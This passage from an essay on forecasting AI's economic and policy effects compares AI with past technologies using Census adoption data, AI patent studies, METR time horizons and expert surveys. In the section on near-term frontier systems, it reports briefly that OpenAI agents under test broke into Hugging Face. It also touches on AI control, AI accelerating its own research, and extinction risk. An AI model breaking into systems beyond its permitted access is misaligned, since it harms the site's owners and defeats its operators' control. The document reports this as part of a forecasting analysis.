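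This weakness matters because knock-on innovation is much of what distinguishes a dynamo from a light bulb. Wide adoption doesn't distinguish them, since the light bulb also spread almost everywhere. Suppose a forecaster uses only these two analogues to estimate the chance that AI gives a lasting boost to growth, with k at 1 as before. She codes them on knock-on innovation and continuing improvement, with the dynamo as (1,1) and the light bulb as (0,0), as Baily and colleagues portray them. If she codes AI as (1,1), the dynamo has weight 1 and the light bulb 0.135, so the forecast is 88 percent. If she is unconvinced by the list of examples and codes AI as (0,1), the two analogues are equally distant and the forecast drops to 50 percent. Two analogues are too few for the percentages to mean much, but the drop shows that a sceptic should question the evidence for knock-on innovation.

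### How many firms use AI

Of the attributes, adoption has the best official record. Since September 2023 the Census Bureau has asked American businesses about AI every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The bureau originally asked whether the business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services." The first estimate was 3.7 percent. According to the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, the share was 4.6 percent at the beginning of 2024 and 10 percent in September 2025.

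In November 2025 the Census Bureau began asking about AI use "in any of its business functions," which also covers marketing, accounting and other work that supports production. The Economic Innovation Group puts AI use at 17.3 percent for that month. Dror Poleg dates the new wording to 17 November and marks it as a break in his chart of the series, so that readers don't mistake the jump for growth.

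The later figures come from the new question. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use at 17 to 20 percent between December 2025 and May 2026, and at 37 percent among firms with at least 250 employees. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (August 2026) report a rise from 18 to 22 percent in eight months on the same question.

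Multiplying the older figures by a single constant would not make them comparable with the newer ones. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, Jeffrey Allen (2026) shows that with the new wording, reported use rose by 47 percent in professional services and by 159 percent in manufacturing. Manufacturers had apparently been using AI much more in their offices than on their production lines, so each industry would need its own constant. Even those constants might be wrong for 2023, when offices had only begun to use chatbots.

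The unit of counting matters at least as much as the wording.

| Period | What the figure counts | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Firms using AI to produce goods or services | 10% | Economic Innovation Group |
| November 2025 | Workers using generative AI at work | 41% | Jeffrey Allen |
| November 2025 | Workers at firms that use large language models | 54% | Jeffrey Allen |
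| November 2025 | Workers at firms that use any AI | 78% | Jeffrey Allen |
| December 2025 | Firms using AI in any business function | 18% | Jeffrey Allen |

All five figures are for the United States in the last four months of 2025. A coder who writes 1 for adoption above 50% would write 0 for three of the rows and 1 for two.

Jeffrey Allen attributes most of the spread in the estimates to differences in who is counted. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 percent of American firms but employ only about 27 percent of workers. Firms with 250 or more employees make up less than 1 percent of firms but employ 56 percent of workers, and they use AI the most. He also suspects that senior managers, who supplied the 54 and 78 percent figures, feel pressure to say that their companies use AI. He thinks the Census figure is the best estimate of the share of businesses using AI, and that 78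 percent is an upper bound on the share of workers with access to AI tools.

Commentators who ignore these differences can draw badly mistaken conclusions. After a Census release of 20 November 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reported that the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by a percentage point to 11 percent, and called demand for the technology surprisingly flimsy. That estimate came from a question about using AI to produce goods and services. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, gives 32 percent for November 2025 to January 2026, also weighted by employment, but based on a question about using AI in any business function. Both wordings are legitimate, but only the broader one covers the office work in which language models are most obviously useful.

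The remedy is to measure AI in the same unit as the past technology. If the record for electricity gives the share of factories with electric motors, the closest match is the Census figure for the share of firms using AI. If it gives the share of factory power that came from electricity, the forecaster needs a measure of how intensively AI is used. One such measure is Jeffrey Allen's figure that 12 percent of workers used generative AI at work every day in the week before the November 2025 survey. The daily figure is the better one by Ding and Dafoe's standard, under which an army with a single dynamo has not adopted electricity.

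### What counts as AI

Even coders who agree on the unit have to decide which systems are AI. Narayanan and Kapoor mean everything that people call AI, Baily and colleagues mean generative AI, and the Census Bureau's original question offered machine learning and voice recognition among its examples. Patents give a way to see how much such choices matter. Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring artificial intelligence*, took the US patents granted from 1990 to 2019 and picked out the AI patents among them in four ways:

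- by keywords for neural networks, robotics and language processing
- by citations to scientific research on AI
- by a method of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), which combines keywords with technical classes
- by a method of the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), which uses a trained classifier and also takes in many inventions that merely apply AI

The four methods produced sets of very different sizes, from about 54,000 patents for the keywords to 595,000 for the patent office's classifier. Of the roughly 732,000 patents in at least one set, 1.37 percent were in all four.

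Hötte and colleagues then measured how general each set was, using the patents that cite it. The index is

G = 1 − Σ pⱼ²

where pⱼ is the share of the citations that come from technology class j, leaving out citations from within the same class. If all the citations come from one class, G is 0. If they come equally from four classes, it is 0.75. A high value means that inventors in many fields built on the patents.

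| Way of identifying AI patents | Number of patents | Generality, broad classes | Generality, finest classes | Growth, 2000–09 | Growth, 2010–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 54,145 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.39 | 3.77 |
| Scientific citations | 178,004 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 1.32 | 0.91 |
| WIPO | 158,652 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 1.21 | 3.02 |
| USPTO | 595,047 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 1.16 | 1.07 |

The smallest set is the most general and the largest is the least general. A plausible explanation is that the largest set includes many end uses of AI, and an end use, such as a better document scanner, gives inventors in other fields less to build on than a new kind of neural network does. The differences between the top and bottom scores are statistically significant, though they nearly vanish when the finest classes are used.

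The 1.37 percent figure makes this position look weaker than it is. Hötte and colleagues find that AI qualifies as a general-purpose technology under all four methods, so a binary coding of generality would be 1 in every case. The coding of growth depends much more on the method. AI patenting sped up in the 2010s in the keyword and WIPO sets but slowed in the other two, so a coder could defend coding AI as either accelerating or not.

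The study is only indirect evidence about deployed systems. A patent records an invention that may never reach a customer, and the data end in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Patents in biochemistry, nanotechnology and climate technology also score high, so a high score does not set AI apart. But the lesson about definitions also applies to today's systems. A coder should name the systems she includes and, where she can, repeat the coding with a broader and a narrower list. If the value holds across the lists, as generality does here, she does not need to settle on one definition.

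### How fast a coding expires

A coding of today's AI systems soon goes out of date. Measured by the same Census question, the share of firms using AI nearly tripled in the two years to September 2025. In McKinsey's surveys, which Baily and colleagues cite, the share of respondents using generative AI rose from about a third in 2023 to two thirds in 2024.

A single product decision can also make a coding outdated. In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor note that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. GPT-5 then began choosing the model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. If a coder had described the typical user's AI just before this change, the description would have been out of date within weeks, even though the more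 capable models were already available.

The codings can be renewed on a schedule, as statistical offices do with prices and employment. The Census survey shows that this is practical, at least for adoption. The right interval depends on the attribute. If the share of firms using AI kept rising by half a percentage point a month, as it did in the eight months to August 2026, it would not pass one half until 2031, so an annual check would be enough for a coder whose threshold is one half. The price of using a model of fixed ability was halving about every three months in the Stanford figures, so it needs checking much more often if it is near a threshold. A renewed coding is comparable with the old one only if the survey question keeps the same wording, or if the people running the survey ask both versions for a while.

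Annual updates keep the description current, but they don't extend it further into the future. A government deciding in October 2026 how to train workers for the 2030s has to use the codings available then. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that effects take decades to follow adoption, this limit matters little, because annual codings would show AI spreading long before its largest effects arrived. If they are wrong, the codings would change at about the same time as the effects the government wanted to forecast.

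## The case for describing the frontier systems expected within a few years

The main reason to code near-term frontier systems is that policies decided now will apply to them. After a government decides in late 2026 what to demand of AI developers, legislators need time to pass a law, and agencies need more time to hire the people who enforce it. The decision will still apply in 2028, when many workers and firms will be using systems that developers are only building now.

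Models can also affect the world before anyone can buy them. In July 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

Unreleased models can also change how soon the next ones arrive. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had not released the models responsible, and that it finished training three of them between July and October. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that effects arise mainly from deployment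 does not fit this case well. Anthropic's staff were using the models heavily, but a coder who looked only at products on sale would have missed them.

### Frontier AI as a category in policy

Policy researchers have called this target "frontier AI" since at least 2023. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) used the term for highly capable foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks) that might have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They called this a "dynamic category". A model may drop out of it as society's defences improve, while better algorithms let developers reach the same dangerous capabilities with less computing power. They admitted that they did not yet have a definition precise enough for binding rules.

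Applying this definition requires a forecast, because a regulator has to judge what a model might be able to do. Using it to code destructive potential is also circular. Only models suspected of being dangerous qualify as frontier AI, so coders who adopt the definition will rate frontier AI "high" every time.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an example of current usage, defines frontier AI by its capabilities, without fixed thresholds for size or training compute, and includes agents and robots built on the models. Under this definition, whether a system counts as frontier AI also depends on its tools and permissions. A model could presumably enter the category without retraining if its owner gave it a web browser and a set of passwords. A coder therefore needs to specify what the model can connect to as well as which model she means.

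Companies have put forecasts into their own rules too. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it handles dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automated research plausibly accounts for the difference. Because expected progress counts, a forecast can trigger a rule that applies today. In early November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on its Anthropic study, thought the company had already crossed it.

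### How METR measures autonomy

Some attributes of future systems are easy to forecast. Spending on frontier training has risen for so long that a coder can rate the fixed cost of the next systems as high without much worry. Autonomy, meaning how much a system can do without human help, is harder to forecast because it has changed so fast. It also has the best-known measurements, METR's time horizons.

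METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled software engineers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do a set of tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it relies on experts' estimates instead. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The curve can be written as

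p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50 percent time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance of success is one half. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80 percent horizon, which is h / 4^(1/b).

The choice between the two makes a large difference. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's original results for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent and 27 minutes at 80 percent, which implies that b is about 0.58. If the same curve held at 95 percent, the horizon would be about two minutes. That is an extrapolation, and METR warns that measuring horizons at very high reliability would take many more short tasks and would be sensitive to faulty ones. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that 50 percent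 is a low bar and does not address reliability. He is right that the reliability level should suit the question. Someone forecasting unsupervised hospital software should not code autonomy from a 50 percent horizon.

A time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, and agents are usually several times faster than a person at the tasks they can complete. METR assumes this person is a new hire or freelancer who knows little about the project. The tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score all of them.

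The table shows the 50 percent horizon over three and a half years. METR (2026) published the first five values in January, when it enlarged its set of tasks. These values predate a correction METR made in March. The next two come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and from Marcus. The last comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which relays a report by The Information on METR's update of 20 November.

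| Model | Released | 50 percent horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 to 3 hours 21 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 | 1 hour 57 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 | 2 hours 50 to 12 hours 9 |
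| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | about 16 hours | upper end not measurable |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week | not given |

The intervals widen because METR can locate a model's horizon only if the model fails some of the tasks. In January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so few remained that could show the upper end of its range. David Rein of METR wrote that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." A coder whose threshold for high autonomy is an eight-hour day could defend either value for that model. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

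METR tried to raise the ceiling in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) by adding much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review, the exponential trend continues on tasks that a computer can check. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new evaluations. Its staff judged none of the results useful, although they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A single number for autonomy hides this difference between tasks that a computer can check and tasks that call for judgement.

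### Which growth rate to extend

To code a system that does not exist yet, a forecaster has to extrapolate from existing ones, and METR's data support several growth rates. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up since 2024. METR's January 2026 figures also give seven months for the whole period, but much shorter doubling times for recent years. The last two columns project the horizon forward at each rate by simple arithmetic.

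| Models used | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | about 48 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | about 330 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | about 5,000 times |

One year ahead, the highest forecast is nearly five times the lowest, and three years ahead it is about a hundred times the lowest. The usual definition of near-term frontier systems covers both horizons, so a coder should say which horizon she means.

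Suppose a coder in January 2026 wanted to predict when a model would reach a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5, the three rates gave August 2026, December 2026 and June 2027. GPT-6 Astra, with a horizon of about a work week, came out in September 2026, although another model may have got there first. The fastest rate came closest, but even at that rate, the predicted date ranged from April to October because of uncertainty about Opus 4.5's own horizon. The result also depends on the new set of tasks, so it is a looser test than it looks. This precision is probably good enough for a yes-or-no coding about a year ahead.

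The choice of tasks affects the trend. When METR enlarged its task set in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. The models had not changed, and the doubling time fell mostly because the estimates for GPT-4 went down and the estimate for GPT-5 went up by 55 percent. Faisal gives 3.6 months as the latest doubling time, which lies between METR's two faster rates.

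A subtler problem is that equal ratios of task length don't correspond to equal differences in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 26 models and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps. This matters for the similarity formula, which uses only the differences between codings. A coder could reduce the problem by using Fithian's curve to convert human time into difficulty before measuring distances. A simple high-or-low coding avoids the problem but loses some information.

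### How near-term forecasts have turned out

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that too few forecasts have been resolved so far to calculate how accurate AI forecasters are in general. Their review for the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, also noted that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release. Some individual forecasts have been right, while others have overestimated or underestimated progress.

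Some forecasts of AI progress were too low. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October was about 2 times, and Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

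Greenblatt may have been off by less than it seems. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times, so the low end of METR's range meets the top of Greenblatt's. METR's estimate may also be too high, because its index covers tasks that are easy to check and the earlier growth it used for comparison may have been unusually slow. But the estimate could be too low if AI takes over more of the research.

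Other forecasts were too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, had models completing tasks that take people months by about now, on a scale like METR's. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, compares this with records of real work inside AI companies. He finds an 80 percent horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. He estimates that the scenario's task lengths were more than 100 times too long. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows the work well may be up to ten times faster. But a 50 percent horizon of a work week is also far short of months, so the forecast was too high on the scenario's own scale as well.

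Mowshowitz nevertheless describes the acceleration that METR found as several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. The scenario was too fast on one attribute and too slow on another, so a forecaster who adopted all its codings would have made both errors.

OpenAI's records again show that measured progress depends heavily on the level of reliability required. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's kind of curve through each pair of rates, with the tasks placed at about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a 50 percent horizon that grew from roughly 50 minutes to 2 hours 15 minutes. The 80 percent horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to 16. This calculation is rough because each curve rests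 on two points, and the 80 percent figures lie far outside the range that OpenAI measured. But it may explain why Naam, who looks at 80 percent, sees slow progress in the same months in which OpenAI reports a doubling of success on some tasks. Success also depends on the kind of work. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but 25 percent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

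Outsiders also can't check some of the most important evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying that the information could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that almost nobody can judge how convincing the data were. A sceptic of claims about unreleased models therefore has to decide how far to trust METR. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion, having changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study.

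### Control and social effect

Even a perfect forecast of time horizons would leave many features of AI uncoded. A forecaster comparing AI with nuclear weapons or electricity also wants to know how easily people can control it and what it will do to society. METR wrote in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that it is unclear how rising capability corresponds to real-world impact. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that METR's tasks mostly lack features such as other agents to deal with and penalties for mistakes. Control matters in conditions close to these. A coder cannot tell from a longer horizon whether a system follows instructions, or whether its operators would notice if it stopped. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, warns that the acceleration it found in programming and mathematics may not extend to work that is harder to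 check.

This is a good objection to extrapolating every attribute from one series, but a coder doesn't have to do that. She can forecast autonomy from the trend and code control separately, using tests of the newest models and the permissions she expects operators to give them. If she can't tell whether control will be easy or hard, she can run the similarity calculation with both values. Her uncertainty matters to the forecast only if the results differ, in which case she knows to look for more evidence about control.

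AI's social effects depend on how firms and workers use it, so records of deployed systems are a better guide to those effects than any benchmark. Sarma and colleagues draw a similar distinction: they recommend basing safety and security measures on developments in capability, and workforce policy changes on effects already visible in the labour market. Researchers asking about cyberattacks in 2028 should therefore code the frontier systems expected by then, while those asking about clerical jobs that year should start from current use.

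Sarma and colleagues also suggest that planners should reconsider their assumptions once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. If "several weeks" means at least two, METR's series was about one doubling short in November 2026 and would reach that length in early 2027 at the latest rate. On OpenAI's research tasks, the rough calculation above leaves about five doublings at about five months each, so AI would reach it near the end of 2028.

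## The case for describing a transformative AI that does not yet exist

A forecaster who wants to know how large AI's effects could become will learn little from the chatbot in a dentist's office, and perhaps not much more from next year's models. Someone in 1810 who rated steam power by what it had done so far would have rated its impact low and compared it with other modest inventions. Yet the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) has pointed out that the eventual impact of the industrial revolution may have been all but guaranteed by that year, even though most of it was still to come. If AI is at a similar point, a coder who rates only what it does now will pick the wrong analogues for questions about its largest effects.

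Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, explained why Open Philanthropy thought about AI in this way. For any cause, the funder asked how large the impact could be, even if that outcome was unlikely, and whether it could compare with the most significant developments in history. He thought most of the causes it worked on could not have an impact that large, but that there was a serious possibility AI could. The argument holds even if the large outcome is unlikely, because a one-in-ten chance of a new industrial revolution can matter more to a funder or a government than a near-certain but modest gain in office productivity. Describing the office software would not help anyone prepare for that revolution.

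Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years of 2016 at 10 percent or more. History alone would suggest a much lower figure, about 0.4 percent for an average 20-year period, since he counts two transitions of that scale in roughly the last 10,000 years. Almost all of his estimate therefore rests on arguments about AI in particular. He found little to go on in expert surveys and trends, and relied more on detailed conversations with a few researchers who were also his friends. Most of these conversations were undocumented, and he did not expect to convince many readers.

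The idea looks less remote than in 2016. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) recommends taking seriously the possibility that AI research will be fully automated within a few years. That rests on extrapolation, and GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can do. But if that happened, a coder's ratings of the research assistants of 2026 would describe tools that people direct, while the forecast would be about AI that does the research itself.

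### What "transformative" means

Karnofsky gives two definitions. The first is conceptual: transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since this leaves a lot to judgement, he adds a more detailed definition, which an AI meets if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

- it could do everything that human scientists do, without their help, in developing some other technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition
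- it could do, unaided and for roughly what it costs to employ people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs in the world or more than half of all wages
- it is itself the main driver of such a transition, as a very advanced surveillance or weapons technology might be

Neither definition strictly implies the other, though Karnofsky thinks anything meeting the second would quite likely meet the first. He wanted a more inclusive term than "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. An AI that greatly sped up science but could do little else might be transformative without being AGI or superintelligence. LessWrong's *Transformative AI* explains that AGI and superintelligence refer to capabilities, while transformative AI refers to effects.

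Other writers use "transformative" for smaller changes. *Defining Unpacking Transformative AI* found that some mean a change like the one electricity or the internal combustion engine brought, while others mean one on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The paper distinguishes transformative from radically transformative AI. Coefficient Giving's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* was written largely to clarify that the funder means the larger scale. A coder who follows the looser usage can treat electricity as a close match for transformative AI. Under the stricter usage, electricity alone is probably too small, and the right comparison is with the whole industrial revolution, which was not a single technology.

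### Existence, deployment and transformation

Anyone coding a transformative AI also has to specify which moment they are describing. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three. The first is when a system with a given capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. The second is when people have integrated that capability into widely used products or ways of working. The third is when the capability begins to have measurable and significant effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states.

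These moments can be far apart. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different things. Narayanan and Kapoor rely largely on the long delays of electrification, but Sarma and colleagues doubt that those delays will simply recur, because companies can distribute software almost instantly and a capable enough AI might help with its own deployment.

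Karnofsky's definitions fall on different sides of this division. An AI that could do most jobs for the same cost as paying workers meets the second definition on the day it exists, even if no employer ever uses it. Under the first, it becomes transformative only if the transition follows. The remark about 1810 adds another moment, when most of the effects have not yet occurred but can no longer be avoided. That moment may be the most important one for policy and is also the hardest to date; historians might still disagree about it two centuries later.

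The choice of which AI to describe can affect policy recommendations. Sarma and colleagues describe policy exercises from 2024 in which participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

### The circularity objection

A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that a coding of transformative AI tells a forecaster anything. The objection has four steps:

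1. By Karnofsky's first definition, transformative AI is AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution.
2. A coder who rates it "high" on impact is therefore repeating the definition. She would have written the same value whatever she knew about AI.
3. The similarity formula then gives more weight to past technologies with a high impact, such as steam power.
4. Those technologies earned their "high" by having enormous effects. If the forecaster now asks whether AI will have enormous effects, the formula returns the answer she put in.

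Defining the AI as transformative can raise the forecast sharply, even if the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI. Suppose that, of four analogues, farming and steam power changed how most people earn a living, while the bicycle and the ballpoint pen did not. Without any coding of AI, the base rate is 50 percent. If the four are coded on impact alone, with 1 for the first two and 0 for the others, and transformative AI is coded as 1, the forecast rises to 73 percent with k at 1 and 95 percent with k at 3.

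The objection is correct about this example, but the first step does not hold for every definition. The description based on jobs does not include a revolution. An AI that could do most jobs for what people are paid to do them would probably change the economy enormously, but it might not if, for instance, laws reserved many jobs for people or firms were slow to reorganise. A coder who starts from that description and writes "high" for impact is making a prediction, and others can ask her for evidence.

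The fourth step depends on the forecaster's question. If she wants to know whether a few producers will control transformative AI, her question already assumes that its impact is large. She can limit her analogues to technologies that had very large effects, then compare them with AI on other attributes. The simplest way to avoid circular reasoning is to leave impact out of the similarity calculation and never use this target to forecast how large the effects will be.

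The remaining attributes escape the objection to the extent that the definition leaves them open, and this varies from one description to another.

| Attribute | AI that causes a revolution | AI that can do all of scientists' work on a revolutionary technology | AI that can do most jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of effects | High by definition | High by definition | Open |
| Generality | Open | Open | High by definition |
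| Autonomy | Open | High by definition | High by definition |
| Cost of use | Open | Open | Around the level of wages |
| Fixed cost of entry | Open | Open | Open |
| Civilian role | Open | Open | Open |
| Destructive potential | Open | Open | Open |
| Ease of control | Open | Open | Open |

Autonomy is the easiest of these to overlook. Two of Karnofsky's descriptions require the AI to be able to work unaided, so a coder who rates it "high" on autonomy is again only copying the definition. The definitions leave destructive potential open, because a revolution can be large without being harmful. A coder can add information in the bottom four rows, which include fixed cost, the attribute that reversed the forecast in the earlier example with nuclear weapons, aircraft, vaccines and the internet.

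The coder still needs evidence for the open attributes, and for some of them she can argue from what any AI is likely to be. A transformative AI would presumably be software, so anyone who obtained the weights could copy it at little cost. To estimate the cost of building it, she has to extend the trend in training expenditure, which again relies on evidence about frontier systems but requires a longer and less reliable extrapolation. In practice, coding transformative AI draws on the same evidence as coding the other targets, and differs mainly in the assumptions she adds.

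### A forecast with an "if" in it

A coding of transformative AI can support a statement of the form "if transformative AI arrives, then this event has such a probability". To get an ordinary forecast out of it, the forecaster also needs the chance that the condition holds and the chance of the event if it doesn't. Writing T for the arrival of transformative AI by the question date and E for the event,

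P(E) = P(T) · P(E given T) + (1 − P(T)) · P(E given not T)

Suppose E is one state gaining military dominance by the middle of the century. The forecaster thinks there is a 0.3 chance of transformative AI by then, a 0.6 chance of dominance if it arrives and a 0.1 chance if it doesn't. The forecast for E is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1, which is 0.25.

The coding can help estimate the 0.6, by pointing to past technologies that had very large effects and that resemble AI in cost of entry or civilian role, but it can't help estimate the 0.3. A forecaster who quotes only the 0.6 is answering a different question. The circularity objection doesn't affect this calculation, which doesn't use the definition as evidence that transformative AI will arrive.

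The 0.1 affects the forecast most. Raising it by ten points adds seven points to the forecast, because the forecaster thinks a world without transformative AI is more likely than one with it. Raising the 0.6 by ten points adds three, and raising the chance of transformative AI by ten points, to 0.4, adds five. The 0.1 is about ordinary AI, so codings of deployed and near-term systems are the natural evidence for it. Even a forecaster who cares mostly about the extreme case shouldn't neglect those codings unless she thinks transformative AI is more likely than not.

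Separating the parts also makes disagreements easier to understand. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that in a December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was a 10 percent chance that future AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. One researcher could reach 10 percent by thinking that very advanced AI is certain to come and has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Another could think that it has a 20 percent chance of arriving and, if it does, a 50 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The two would presumably disagree about how much to spend on preparing for it and about what new evidence would change their minds.

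### What surveys add, and what the wording changes

Surveys are one source of estimates of the chance that transformative AI arrives by a given date. In four rounds since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has asked researchers who publish at leading AI venues about two events close to Karnofsky's job-based description.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the autumn 2023 round of a survey, which had 2,778 respondents. It defines high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour as the point when machines could do the same for every occupation. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116, although one would expect the two dates to be close together, since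 occupations seem to consist of tasks.

Both years come from an average of fitted curves, not from the median of the dates people wrote down. Each respondent supplied three pairs, each consisting of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's pairs, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50 percent.

Sarma and colleagues quote the same two years, but they describe the survey wrongly in two places. Large language models drafted most of their text, which they checked themselves. They write that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability, but respondents were told to "Think feasibility, not adoption." They also attribute to the survey a weaker definition of high-level machine intelligence from an earlier survey, under which a machine need only do most professions as well as a typical person.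 Readers could conclude from these descriptions that the 69 years between the dates are the time from capability to deployment. The questionnaire's wording rules that out, although Grace and colleagues think that some respondents may have had adoption in mind anyway.

It is unclear why people expected the full automation of labour to come later than machine intelligence. Only the question about machine intelligence asked them to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. The question about labour followed several about particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, and thinking about those may have made full automation seem further off. People may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".

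The format of the question also affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents were given probabilities and named the year by which they thought high-level machine intelligence would be that likely. Their 50 percent point was 17 years away. The other half were given years and named the probability for each, and their 50 percent point was 34 years away. The 50 percent forecast for the same event, under the same definition, was therefore about 2040 in one format and 2057 in the other. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, and gave both equal weight.

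AI Impacts published the latest round in September 2026 under the headline *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio, a Hungarian news site, reports the new dates, which are shown here beside those from the previous two rounds.

| Survey taken | Researchers | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
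| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
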